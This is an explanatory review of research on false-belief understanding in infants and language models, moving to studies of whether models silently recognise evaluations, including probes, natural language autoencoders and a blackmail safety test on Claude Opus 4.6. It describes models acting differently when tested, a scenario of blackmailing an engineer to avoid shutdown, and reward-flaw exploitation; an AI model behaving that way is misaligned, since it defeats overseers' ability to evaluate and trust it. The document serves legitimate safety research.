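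Very young children may not even use the simple rule when they watch a film. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months with hide-and-seek animations in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. The adults' looks differed between the two cases in the predicted way, but the toddlers' did not. Zimmer, who worked on the project, reports in a doctoral thesis that toddlers looked towards the real hiding place in both cases, and did so more strongly when the chaser was ignorant, a pattern nobody had predicted. Zimmer suspects that the task caused this, perhaps through a difference in timing between the films, because other studies suggest that toddlers notice what people don't know.

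The study was part of ManyBabies, a network of over 800 researchers founded to repeat infant experiments on a large scale. A review of its first decade, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concludes that some problems with current methods will remain no matter how many babies take part.

### Heyes's argument from novelty, and the replies

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has a more radical explanation. In two papers from 2014, she argued that general processes such as perception, attention and memory could produce the children's looks in these experiments, without the children considering what anyone knows. Novelty is important to her argument because infants tend to look longer at whatever differs from what they have just seen. In the watermelon experiment, they had watched the actor reach into the green box several times before the test. A reach into the yellow box was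 new, so they might have looked longer at it regardless of what the actor believed.

This explanation doesn't easily fit another condition of the same experiment. When the actor had watched the watermelon move to the yellow box, infants looked longer if she reached into the *green* one, though they had seen her do that before. The novelty account could explain this only if her presence during the move changed what the infants noticed or remembered, which is possible but makes the account less simple.

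Distraction could explain the results from the film with the two windows. Kulke and colleagues note that the ringing phone might divert viewers' attention. A child who stops following the ball when the phone rings will remember it in the box where it was at that moment, which in both versions is where the actor thinks it is. She would then look at the correct window without representing any belief. But distraction should have produced the same result in Copenhagen and Budapest, where a bell rang at the same points, and it didn't.

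Researchers who think infants understand false beliefs reply that gaze is only part of the evidence. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) concluded that when 18-month-olds step in before an adult makes a mistake, they do so because they recognise that the adult has a false belief and is not merely ignorant. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, reports that toddlers judged agents by their intentions, even when a false belief about a toy's location led to an unintended result. Novelty alone does not readily explain either finding. But experiments in which infants help or interact with someone also have a mixed replication record.

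Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) take a middle position. They argue that toddlers have a practical understanding of belief when dealing directly with a misinformed person, and only later learn to step back and judge what such a person thinks or will do. This would explain why a toddler might help a mistaken adult in the room but show no sign of understanding while watching one on a screen, and it would make interactive tasks a fairer test than films.

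### What a claim of unspoken belief tracking has to show

**The effect should replicate.** The 2007 result looked very unlikely to be luck, but it disappeared when researchers tested more children. A low probability of a chance result does not rule out a lucky choice of participants or a test that fails to elicit the behaviour it is meant to measure. Researchers should first confirm that participants can do the simple version of the task, and they should not have to exclude most participants to show this.

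**The evidence should hold up against an ignorance control.** Researchers need to test how a child or language model treats a person with no belief about the matter, as well as a mistaken person and a well-informed one. A child or model that tracks belief should expect the mistaken person to make one particular error, but should not expect that error from the ignorant person.

**Different measures should agree.** Looking and speaking disagree in these findings, so support has to come from several silent measures that agree with one another and differ from the spoken answers. Barone and colleagues came close to finding this. Within each condition, first looks, looking times and the placing of the sieve correlated with one another at between 0.55 and 0.82, and almost none of them was related to the spoken answers. But first looks and looking times did not reliably distinguish a mistaken bear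 from an ignorant one, so measures that agree can still reflect something simpler than belief.

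## Do language models represent what other agents believe, and do they use it?

A language model can fail a false-belief question while its activations contain the right answer. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) found this using short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions.

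Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement about what the pitcher contains. They gave each statement two labels, one for whether it is true from Noor's point of view and one for whether it is true for the reader, who knows everything that happened.

| | "The pitcher contains almond milk" | "The pitcher contains oat milk" |
|---|---|---|
| Noor saw the swap | True for Noor, true for the reader | False for Noor, false for the reader |
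| Noor did not see it | False for Noor, true for the reader | True for Noor, false for the reader |

They fed these texts to Mistral-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At the end of each text they recorded the output of every attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to the current one. Each head puts out a list of numbers, x, and a probe turns that list into an estimated probability that the statement is true for Noor:

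p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that p is as close as possible to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones. Each head had one probe for Noor's label and another for the reader's.

Probes on many attention heads predicted the reader's label accurately. For Noor's label, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time on examples they had not been trained on.

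Mistral's answers were much worse. When asked what a character believed and given two options, the model chose correctly in 95% of the stories where the character had seen the change, but in only 33% of those where she hadn't. Guessing would have given 50%, so Mistral was usually naming what was really in the pitcher, much as three-year-olds do.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the information in the heads affected these answers by steering the heads where the probes had worked best. The last column shows how often Mistral got both versions of the same story right.

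| Push applied to Mistral-7B | Character did not see | Character saw | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Random direction | 33% | 97% | 32% |
| Towards "true for the character" | 30% | 96% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the reader" | 49% | 84% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the reader" | 66% | 85% | 58% |

The last push, along the joint-belief direction, doubled the false-belief score. Since a random push had no effect, Mistral's answer must have depended on something specific in those heads.

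A push could raise the false-belief score simply by making the model favour the old contents in every story. That seems to have happened in a second model, DeepSeek-7B. Its false-belief score rose from 47% to 74%, but it got both versions right in only 38% of stories, compared with 37% without steering and 40% with a random push. In Mistral, the share of stories with both versions right nearly doubled. A general shift towards the old contents could do that only if Mistral already processed the two versions differently, with a strong bias towards reality masking the difference. This resembles Leslie's account of three-year-olds, in which children default to their own view.

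The resemblance to the gaze experiments is weaker. Children seemed to look, without any help, where Sam would go. Mistral held information about Noor's belief but made little use of it. Its only behaviour was its answer, which mostly matched reality until the researchers intervened.

### Belief, or "did not see"?

The probes might have picked up something simpler than belief. A probe that detected only whether Noor saw the swap would fail to predict Noor's label, because each row of the first table has one statement that is true for her and one that is false. The best heads must therefore relate what she saw to the statement's content.

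The joint-belief direction doesn't require even that. It picks out a single cell of the table, where Noor did not see the swap and the statement names the old milk, and a probe can find that cell by adding two separate facts. So the push with the large effect is the one that a simpler explanation fits best. The push based on Noor's label alone had no effect, perhaps because the signal for the reader's view overpowered it, as Zhu and colleagues suggest.

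They also traced which words in a story most influenced the joint-belief direction. As both explanations predict, these included the character's goal, her first action, the change itself, and the sentence about whether she saw it.

Noor always starts with a belief about the milk, since she filled the pitcher herself. The stories therefore lack the ignorance control that separated a mistaken bear from an ignorant one. A control story could have Noor begin her shift after the swap, having seen neither milk go in. If the heads track belief, they should mark neither statement as true for her. If they only combine "did not see" with "the old milk", they should represent her as expecting oat milk.

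In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to models that process video. Two agents move between three rooms on a small grid, and a closed door hides what happens behind it. Using probes, the researchers again found attention heads that distinguished one agent's view from the complete view, and steering those heads improved the models' answers. But these stories also come only in pairs, one with a true belief and one with a false belief.

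### How a model looks up what someone believes

Probes can show that information is present without showing how the model arrived at it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B works out what a character believes. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The researchers asked the model what one of them believes a container holds, and told it to answer "unknown" if the character is unaware.

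When the question is about Carla and her own container, the model seems to work as follows:

1. While reading, it labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Carla is the second character and coffee is the second drink.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels of Carla and her container.
3. When the question arrives, it carries those two labels to the end of the prompt and matches them with the stored ones. The match gives it the label "second drink".
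4. It uses that label to find the word "coffee" and bring it forward as the answer.

Prakash and colleagues call each retrieval a lookback, because the model returns to an earlier word for information once a question requires it.

The best evidence for the labels comes from a second story, in which the right answer was "tea" and tea was the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the final token from that story's run into the original run. When they copied it from layers after the 56th, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea", so the word itself must have reached the final token by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. Beer was the first drink in the original story, so these layers must have carried the label "first drink" rather than the name of any drink.

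Another lookback deals with whether one character can observe the other, which some stories state. When the researchers replaced the activations for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", the model named the drink instead of answering "unknown".

These stories include ignorant characters, which Noor's lack. Each container gets one drink and keeps it, so characters may not know what it holds, but they are never mistaken about it, and tracking access is enough to answer every question. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also applies to BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, where characters do hold false beliefs.

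To represent someone's false belief, a model must keep track of both what that person believes and what is true. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." In models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they found that one part of the activations holds a colour and another selects whether to report the believed colour or the real one.

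The part that holds the colour does not distinguish belief from reality. Steele and colleagues found the activations that controlled answers about Anna's belief, and altering them changed answers about the real cup almost as effectively. The part that selects between the real colour and the one Anna believes in sits at the end of the question. Copying it from a text about someone else's belief made the model switch from the real colour to Anna's every time, and never carried over the colour from the other text. Removing it from one model, OLMo-2-7B, lowered accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, so the model does use this part when it answers.

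Steele and colleagues also tested beliefs that the text does not state. Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. In about 99% of cases, swapping which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer about her belief.

One of their controls shows how a probe can mislead. A probe at the word for the colour identified with perfect accuracy whether that colour belonged to a belief or to reality, but the activations that controlled the answer at that point did not distinguish the two. A researcher who had run only the probe might have looked for the separation in the wrong place.

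### Beliefs, photographs and copied lists

Showing that a model uses certain activations doesn't establish what they represent. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested this with a control from developmental psychology, the outdated photograph. In the belief version of one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and the truck moves to Juniper Lane after she drives off. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before it moves. The first version asks where Alice would go to find the truck, and the second asks where the photograph shows it. Both answers are Elm Avenue, but only the first question is about what someone believes.

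A third version replaces the story with a pair of short Python programs. One copies a list and then changes the original, so the copy keeps the old value. In the other, a second name refers to the same list, so a change made through either name appears under both.

Sahin and colleagues took each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B, replaced its output with the output from a matched prompt, and measured how much the answer shifted. Mostly the same heads mattered in every version. Their effects on answers about beliefs correlated at 0.87 with their effects on answers about code, and at 0.76 with their effects on answers about photographs.

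Steering gave stronger evidence. A direction computed from photographs shifted answers about Alice's belief slightly more than one computed from beliefs, and a direction computed from code had about three-quarters of the belief direction's effect. On questions about code, though, the belief direction had only 36% of the code direction's effect, so the three versions don't share everything.

These heads seem to respond when a stored version of something no longer matches the current one, whether the old version is in someone's mind, on film or in a computer's memory. Later heads retrieve either the old or the current value. When the researchers changed this mismatch signal, the later heads switched their attention between the two locations in the story. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the signal determines which value a lookback retrieves.

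Human brains appear to work differently. One region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Sahin and colleagues found nothing specific to beliefs in the models, but they tested only simple stories and do not rule out that belief-specific mechanisms exist.

This complicates the test for silent use in the coding agent. Its activations might signal that the noon report is out of date without representing that the reviewer believes the report. Steering that signal could change the closing summary, and the agent would seem to be using her belief when it was only using the fact that the report was out of date. A better test would have two reviewers, one of whom has learned of the failure, because a mismatch signal that isn't tied to a particular person would not differ between them. Sahin and colleagues list this kind of comparison,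 between what Alice and Bob each have stored, as future work.

### How well this holds up outside simple stories

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models short passages in which an object is moved, ending with phrases such as "John thinks the book is in the". They compared the probabilities each model assigned to the old and new locations. Only 14 models responded reliably to whether John had seen the move. The best model reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for people, and the average was 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

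Models have done worse on more complicated stories. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study that generated stories with varied combinations of people leaving, talking and moving things, then searched for the ones that were hard for models. GPT-4o answered 9% of those hard stories correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none. Adults sometimes fail on altered stories too. Hu and colleagues warn that such stories may require general reasoning as well as theory of mind, so a model could fail for lack of either.

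According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), internal representations of belief are more reliable in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

Results from small models may not apply to larger ones. Steele and colleagues found that models with three billion parameters could not reliably work out Carol's belief, while those with seven billion could. A mechanism missing from one model may therefore exist in another just over twice its size. Outside researchers can study the answers of the strongest commercial models but not their activations.

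### Right about the belief, wrong about the action

Models can also fail in the opposite way, stating another agent's belief correctly but not applying it. Hu and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 tracked characters' beliefs but struggled to act on them.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this problem, with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks. The model then answers three questions: whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable.

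An updated version of the benchmark includes these results. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50% mean that a model consistently made the same mistake. GPT-4o usually judged Mary as though she had known about the mould, even after stating that she had not.

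The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look. Every main character in *SimpleToM* is unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always no, and a model that tends to answer no would score well without considering what Mary knows. Llama-3.2-1B scored 92% on this question, while the version with three times as many parameters scored 62%. To rule out this explanation, the benchmark needs some characters who do know about the mould.

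Models predicted a character's behaviour more accurately when Gu and colleagues included the model's earlier answer about the character's awareness in the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 67% to 97%, and GPT-4o's from 50% to 83%. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less, and one transcript suggests why. In the story, a neighbour sees Emily carrying a toolbox that has a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and concluded that the neighbour would call animal control, without considering whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

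Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, express the problem as a difference between two accuracies:

gap = accuracy on explicit questions − accuracy on applied questions

*SimpleToM* tests models with explicit questions about a character's mental state and applied questions that require using it, such as predicting the character's behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4% on mental states but 28.9% on behaviour. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%.

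Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The model may lack some of the reasoning that leads from a belief to an action, or it may have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it under ordinary conditions. The effect of the reminder favours the second, but they caution that this does not prove the model already had the knowledge, because the reminder supplies the step it had skipped. Worked examples raised accuracy on behaviour to 66% but lowered accuracy on judgments of that behaviour from 26% to 14%. If the examples had taught Llama to apply beliefs in general, both should have risen.

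The size of the gap also depends on the test, and the 70-point figure comes from one small model on one benchmark. Gu and colleagues measured the same Llama model at 88% and 39%, a gap of about 50 points. Saxena and colleagues found gaps from slightly below zero to 8.5 points when they tested their three models on OpenToM, a benchmark with longer stories. On another benchmark, which follows mental states as they change over time, one model did better on the applied questions.

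### Stronger models and silent moves

GPT-5's gap between awareness and behaviour was 34 points, which is still large but about half the gap Saxena and colleagues found in Llama. OpenAI has since released several newer models. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested some of the strongest models of early 2026 on a task that required them to act on another player's belief.

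The task is a text game between two teams of two. Players walk in and out of a room while others move objects between containers. At the end of a scene, the game announces which player must name the contents of one container, and a correct answer earns a point. The model can first tell or ask a player something, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, so the model should inform its teammate only when the teammate would otherwise answer incorrectly.

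In one condition, the models could write only their move. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, but the most recent ones matched the ten human players on the tasks about other people's knowledge and beliefs. This is good evidence that a model can act on what someone else knows without putting any of it into words.

It is less clear whether the models were tracking belief. Ackerman looked more closely at a group of the more capable models, which made the right move 89% of the time when the teammate had either been in the room for the last change or missed it. A rule such as "tell him if he was out of the room" would be enough for that. In a second task, the teammate had always left, and the model had to work out whether his belief was still correct, since in some scenes the contents changed while he was away and then changed back. Accuracy fell to 64%, not far above the 50% expected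 from guessing, though results varied widely between models.

The models that Ackerman questioned about the same scenes correctly named the content of the teammate's false belief 99.7% of the time, and GPT-5.2-chat and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes. Their answers about whether the teammate knew the contents were 95% correct. A habit of saying no cannot explain this, because some teammates did know.

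However, the difference between 99.7% and 64% exaggerates the failure. The spoken question was about mistaken teammates, but many of the wrong moves involved teammates who were already right, and the models tended to tell them what they already knew. The models may have represented the belief correctly but failed to suppress a habitual move, which is closer to a failure of self-control than of theory of mind.

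When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed, accuracy on the second task rose to 97%. The best models were nearly perfect on every task when they could reason in text before moving. At least in these models, then, the gap between stating a belief and applying it depends heavily on whether the belief is already written down.

The coding agent could therefore answer "What does the reviewer think about the tests?" correctly even if her belief had no effect on the summary, and it could answer wrongly even if her belief were represented in its activations. The models in the game acted on what a teammate knew without writing any reasoning, but the rules forbade them to write any, so the result doesn't show what they would have left out if they had been free to write.

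## Do models recognise tests without saying so?

A coding agent can recognise that a job is staged without any idea of what its grader has read or concluded, so test recognition is easier to look for inside a model than a belief about a reviewer. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that frontier models, the most capable ones available, could distinguish evaluations from real use fairly well. Models sometimes said so unprompted. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus came across an out-of-place sentence while searching a text for information, and remarked that this was probably a test.

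Recognition that a model does not mention is harder to find. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, point out that asking a model "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test, so they used probes instead. They wrote short questions about whether the model was aware of being evaluated, answered each with both "Yes" and "No", and recorded Llama-3.3-70B's activations at the answer. They averaged the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations to get a direction, much as Heidari and colleagues did, and used it to score other prompts, some from tests and some from ordinary use.

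They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The probe reached 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length. But a direction computed from "Yes" and "No" answers alone, with no question about testing, reached 0.682, so some of the probe's signal may reflect "yes" in general rather than testing. Nguyen and colleagues also chose the best of the model's 80 layers using the same prompts they used to calculate the reported score, which probably inflates it slightly.

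Nguyen and colleagues ran the probe on four sets of prompts for detecting deception, and it classed 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts in the respective sets as test-like. They conclude that such tests may already look artificial to models. But the prompts it classed as tests often had more formatting, and it could also class real users' maths questions as test-like if they resembled benchmark problems. A model that represented only that the text looks like an exam, and not that anyone was examining it, would produce much the same results.

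Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They report that the signal grows with model size along a power law, a curve on which every doubling in size multiplies the signal by the same factor. The evidence for a power law is thin. They left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its smaller models gave unusually strong signals and its larger ones did not improve on them, which they thought might reflect exposure to benchmark questions in training. The largest Gemma model did not fit the curve either, and GPT-OSS-20B's score changed substantially with the template used to format the conversation. They also used only the best layer of each model, which may favour larger models because they usually have more layers to choose from.

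It is still plausible that larger models represent the distinction more clearly. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that their curve could help forecast deceptive behaviour, but they did not measure any behaviour.

### Turning an activation into sentences

A probe can answer only the question that its builders thought to ask. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic published a tool that needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models to work as a pair:

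- The activation verbaliser receives a single activation from the model under study and writes a few snippets of text describing it.
- The activation reconstructor receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation.

Both begin as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. Together they form a natural language autoencoder. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

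loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The loss ‖h − R(z)‖² is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries in two lists of numbers, h and R(z). A description can lower this loss only by carrying information about the activation, so training to rebuild the activation should also make the description more informative.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report their success as the share of variance explained:

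share explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average. So the descriptions capture most of the variation, but a model's recognition of a test could be in the part they leave out.

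Training had two stages, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation as input writes nonsense. The researchers first cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model would need to keep track of there. They trained the verbaliser to produce these notes from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the notes, which brought the share explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

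The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code in which, for example, the order of the snippets carried the information. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The share explained fell only slightly each time, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

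The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture anything the model uses. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the description already contained the rhyme "rabbit". The researchers edited the description so that rabbits became mice and carrots became cheese. They rebuilt one activation from the original text and one from the edited text, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". Some of the results were garbled, and the researchers count only about half the attempts as successes. At least in this case, the description had captured a plan that affected what the model wrote.

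### Silent recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to retire it and that he is having an affair. In the run that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its reasoning contained no suspicion of a test. Yet the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

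To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, excluding its calls to tools such as a file editor. They produced a description for each token and had a grader, another language model, decide whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did so. A separate grader looked for awareness in what the model had written.

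The hard part was separating references to a test from descriptions of the subject or format. Some of the examples show how the grader distinguished the two. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real software faults, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Evaluation | Counted as awareness | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Factual honesty | Calling the text a language model benchmark from 2024 | Describing a careful comparison of several sources |
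| SWE-bench | Noting that the text fits the "swebench task format" | Describing methodical work on the code of Django, a web framework |
| GPQA | Calling the problem a "GPQA-style question" | Likening the problem to one from an Indian chemistry exam |

The researchers ran this procedure on nine evaluations of capability and seven of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. Verbalised awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test.

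Some of this evidence doesn't show that the model knew it was being tested. A model can represent "GPQA-style question" without representing that anyone will assess its answer, and the grader counts both as recognising a test. This distinction matters most for well-known capability benchmarks, whose questions a model may have seen in training. One description of the blackmail test contained "This is a safety evaluation context", which is much harder to read as a remark about format.

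### What one flag in fifty means

A rule that needs only one flagged token is sensitive to very rare errors. Suppose the activations in an ordinary transcript contain nothing about tests, but each token has an independent chance p of a false flag. The share of transcripts that the rule would flag is then:

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

If p is 0.1%, or one mistake in a thousand descriptions, this comes to 4.9%, which is enough to bring an evaluation almost to the 5% line. If p were 1%, the rule would flag 39% of transcripts.

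The real error rate must be low, because the rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Two of the researchers also read 186 descriptions and agreed with the grader on 97% of them. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of descriptions, the rule would flag 78% of ordinary transcripts, so the grader must be much more reliable than that on descriptions of everyday work.

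Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions may well have been accurate, and the mistake was to treat the topic of a conversation as the model's belief about its purpose. Such errors are not independent, because a conversation about evaluations can lead the verbaliser to mention them at many tokens. The simple calculation illustrates how the rule magnifies small errors, but it does not model the errors that actually occurred.

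Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the 4% as an approximate noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. If the tool flagged 6% of an evaluation's transcripts, that rate might not differ from the rate for ordinary coding, but a rate of 40% clearly would.

### Checking for a belief that nobody can observe

The researchers checked the tool by changing things that ought to make the model more or less likely to think it is in a test, and seeing whether the readings moved in the same direction. They could not use the normal method of comparing readings with the truth, because nobody knows what the model takes its situation to be, and the model might not answer a direct question honestly. Ruffman and colleagues had checked children's bets in much the same way, by creating doubt and seeing whether the bets changed.

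**Tests against real use.** Transcripts from evaluations should show more awareness than transcripts from real users, and in general they did. Besides the coding sessions, the researchers used ordinary conversations with Claude and conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful requests or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The flagged conversations were a tougher comparison because they resemble safety tests in subject and tone. Measured awareness was low, though not zero, on all of these real-use transcripts, which makes it less likely that the tool registers test awareness whenever a conversation becomes harmful or hostile.

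To steer the model, the researchers computed a direction from the difference between a prompt saying the model was being tested and a matched prompt that did not say so. They added or subtracted a small amount of this direction at every layer while the model worked through six evaluations. Measured awareness rose on all six when they added it and fell on all six when they subtracted it, including on benchmarks where the model never mentioned a test. In older transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.6, only three of nine alignment evaluations showed much awareness before steering. On those three, awareness fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more of the direction.

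This check is partly circular. The researchers inserted a "testing" pattern into the activations, including those at the layer the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser was describing activations with more "testing" in them. This shows that the tool can detect such a pattern, but it is weaker evidence that the pattern amounts to a belief when it arises naturally. The results are also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's earlier work on the same model. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the model's system card, Anthropic found that steering reduced verbalised awareness but could leave unverbalised awareness much as it was.

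The researchers had Claude rewrite the users' messages in eleven evaluations to read more like real requests. For example, one GPQA question gives data from a chemical analysis and four lettered options. In the rewritten version, a chemist begins "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized", gives the same data, and asks which of four compounds it could be. Measured awareness of being tested stayed the same or fell on all eleven evaluations, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

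The score could fall after rewriting because the model has become less suspicious, or because the tool only registers exam formatting, which the rewriting removes. Steering avoids this problem because it doesn't change the prompt's text, and the comparison with harmful real conversations addresses a different alternative explanation. Together, the checks make it hard to explain the readings without some internal signal that tracks how test-like the situation is. They don't establish how close that signal is to the thought "someone is testing me".

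### Invented details and missed remarks

The descriptions often contain falsehoods. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such inventions usually fit the text's general theme. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore advise readers to trust themes and repeated claims, but their own scoring rule accepts a single description at a single token. The low rate on ordinary coding suggests that the verbaliser rarely invents a test out of nothing. However, they could check only claims about the text, since nobody can look up what the model was thinking.

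More subtly, the verbaliser might make an inference that the model under study never made. Suppose the model's activation represents an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown. The verbaliser, which began as a copy of the same model, might conclude from these that the scenario is a safety test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than with a direct question, because the verbaliser sees only one activation and cannot combine clues from the whole transcript. The training notes may add to the problem, because the instructions to Opus 4.5 suggested recording, among other things, signs of genre, and "benchmark" is a genre.

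The percentages are also uncalibrated, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model sees a 20% chance that it is in a test, or that it believes it is in one in a fifth of cases. If the researchers had sampled 100 tokens from each transcript, every score above zero would probably have been higher. The scores are useful for comparing two evaluations, or two versions of the same one, scored by the same rule.

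The tool can also miss recognition. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than appeared in the model's written responses, partly because it samples only some of the tokens. A response can run to several thousand tokens, and only a sentence or two may be about whether the scenario is a test. If 20 tokens out of 5,000 carried the signal, a random sample of 50 would include at least one of them only about 18% of the time.

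But when the researchers looked at tokens right next to the written remark, the descriptions there showed no sign of awareness either. The signal may have been in the part of the activation that the description leaves out, or in another layer. The autoencoder reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Marks and colleagues had trained a smaller Claude model for earlier work to exploit known flaws in its reward system. In a separate experiment on that model, an autoencoder reading a layer just before the midpoint picked up references to those flaws, but one reading a layer two-thirds of the way through did not. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to recognise a test.

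More thorough sampling would help, but the verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing a full transcript therefore becomes impractical when it is longer than roughly ten thousand tokens.

### How close the model came to saying it

Another measure takes less work because it needs neither a probe nor a second model. Before a language model writes each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and converts these scores into probabilities. Researchers can use these probabilities to work out how likely the model was to write a sentence that it did not write. At the end of each sentence in the chain of thought, they insert "The user might be testing" and multiply the probabilities that the model assigns to the phrase's tokens.

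Suppose the five words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. The whole sentence then has a probability of 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000, so a reader of the transcripts would almost never see it. But if the same sentence has a probability of 3 in a million after another prompt, the model is a hundred times more likely to voice the suspicion after the first prompt, and a single run can show the difference.

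On Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, this measure distinguished prompts in the Fortress safety benchmark from real conversations in the WildChat collection with an AUROC of 0.79, using one run per prompt. Counting how often the model openly mentioned a test reached only 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. The probabilities already separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.74 before the model had written any reasoning. A second model, Qwen 3 32B, gave similar results.

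Scores were almost the same whether or not Kimi mentioned a test during the run. Whether a run contained such a remark accounted for 0.4% of the variation in the measure, while whether its prompt ever produced one in 100 attempts accounted for 24.9%. Much of the silence in these transcripts is therefore due to chance. If a prompt leads the model to mention a test in 5 runs out of 100, the other 95 count as unverbalised, but they may differ from those 5 only in the words the model happened to produce.

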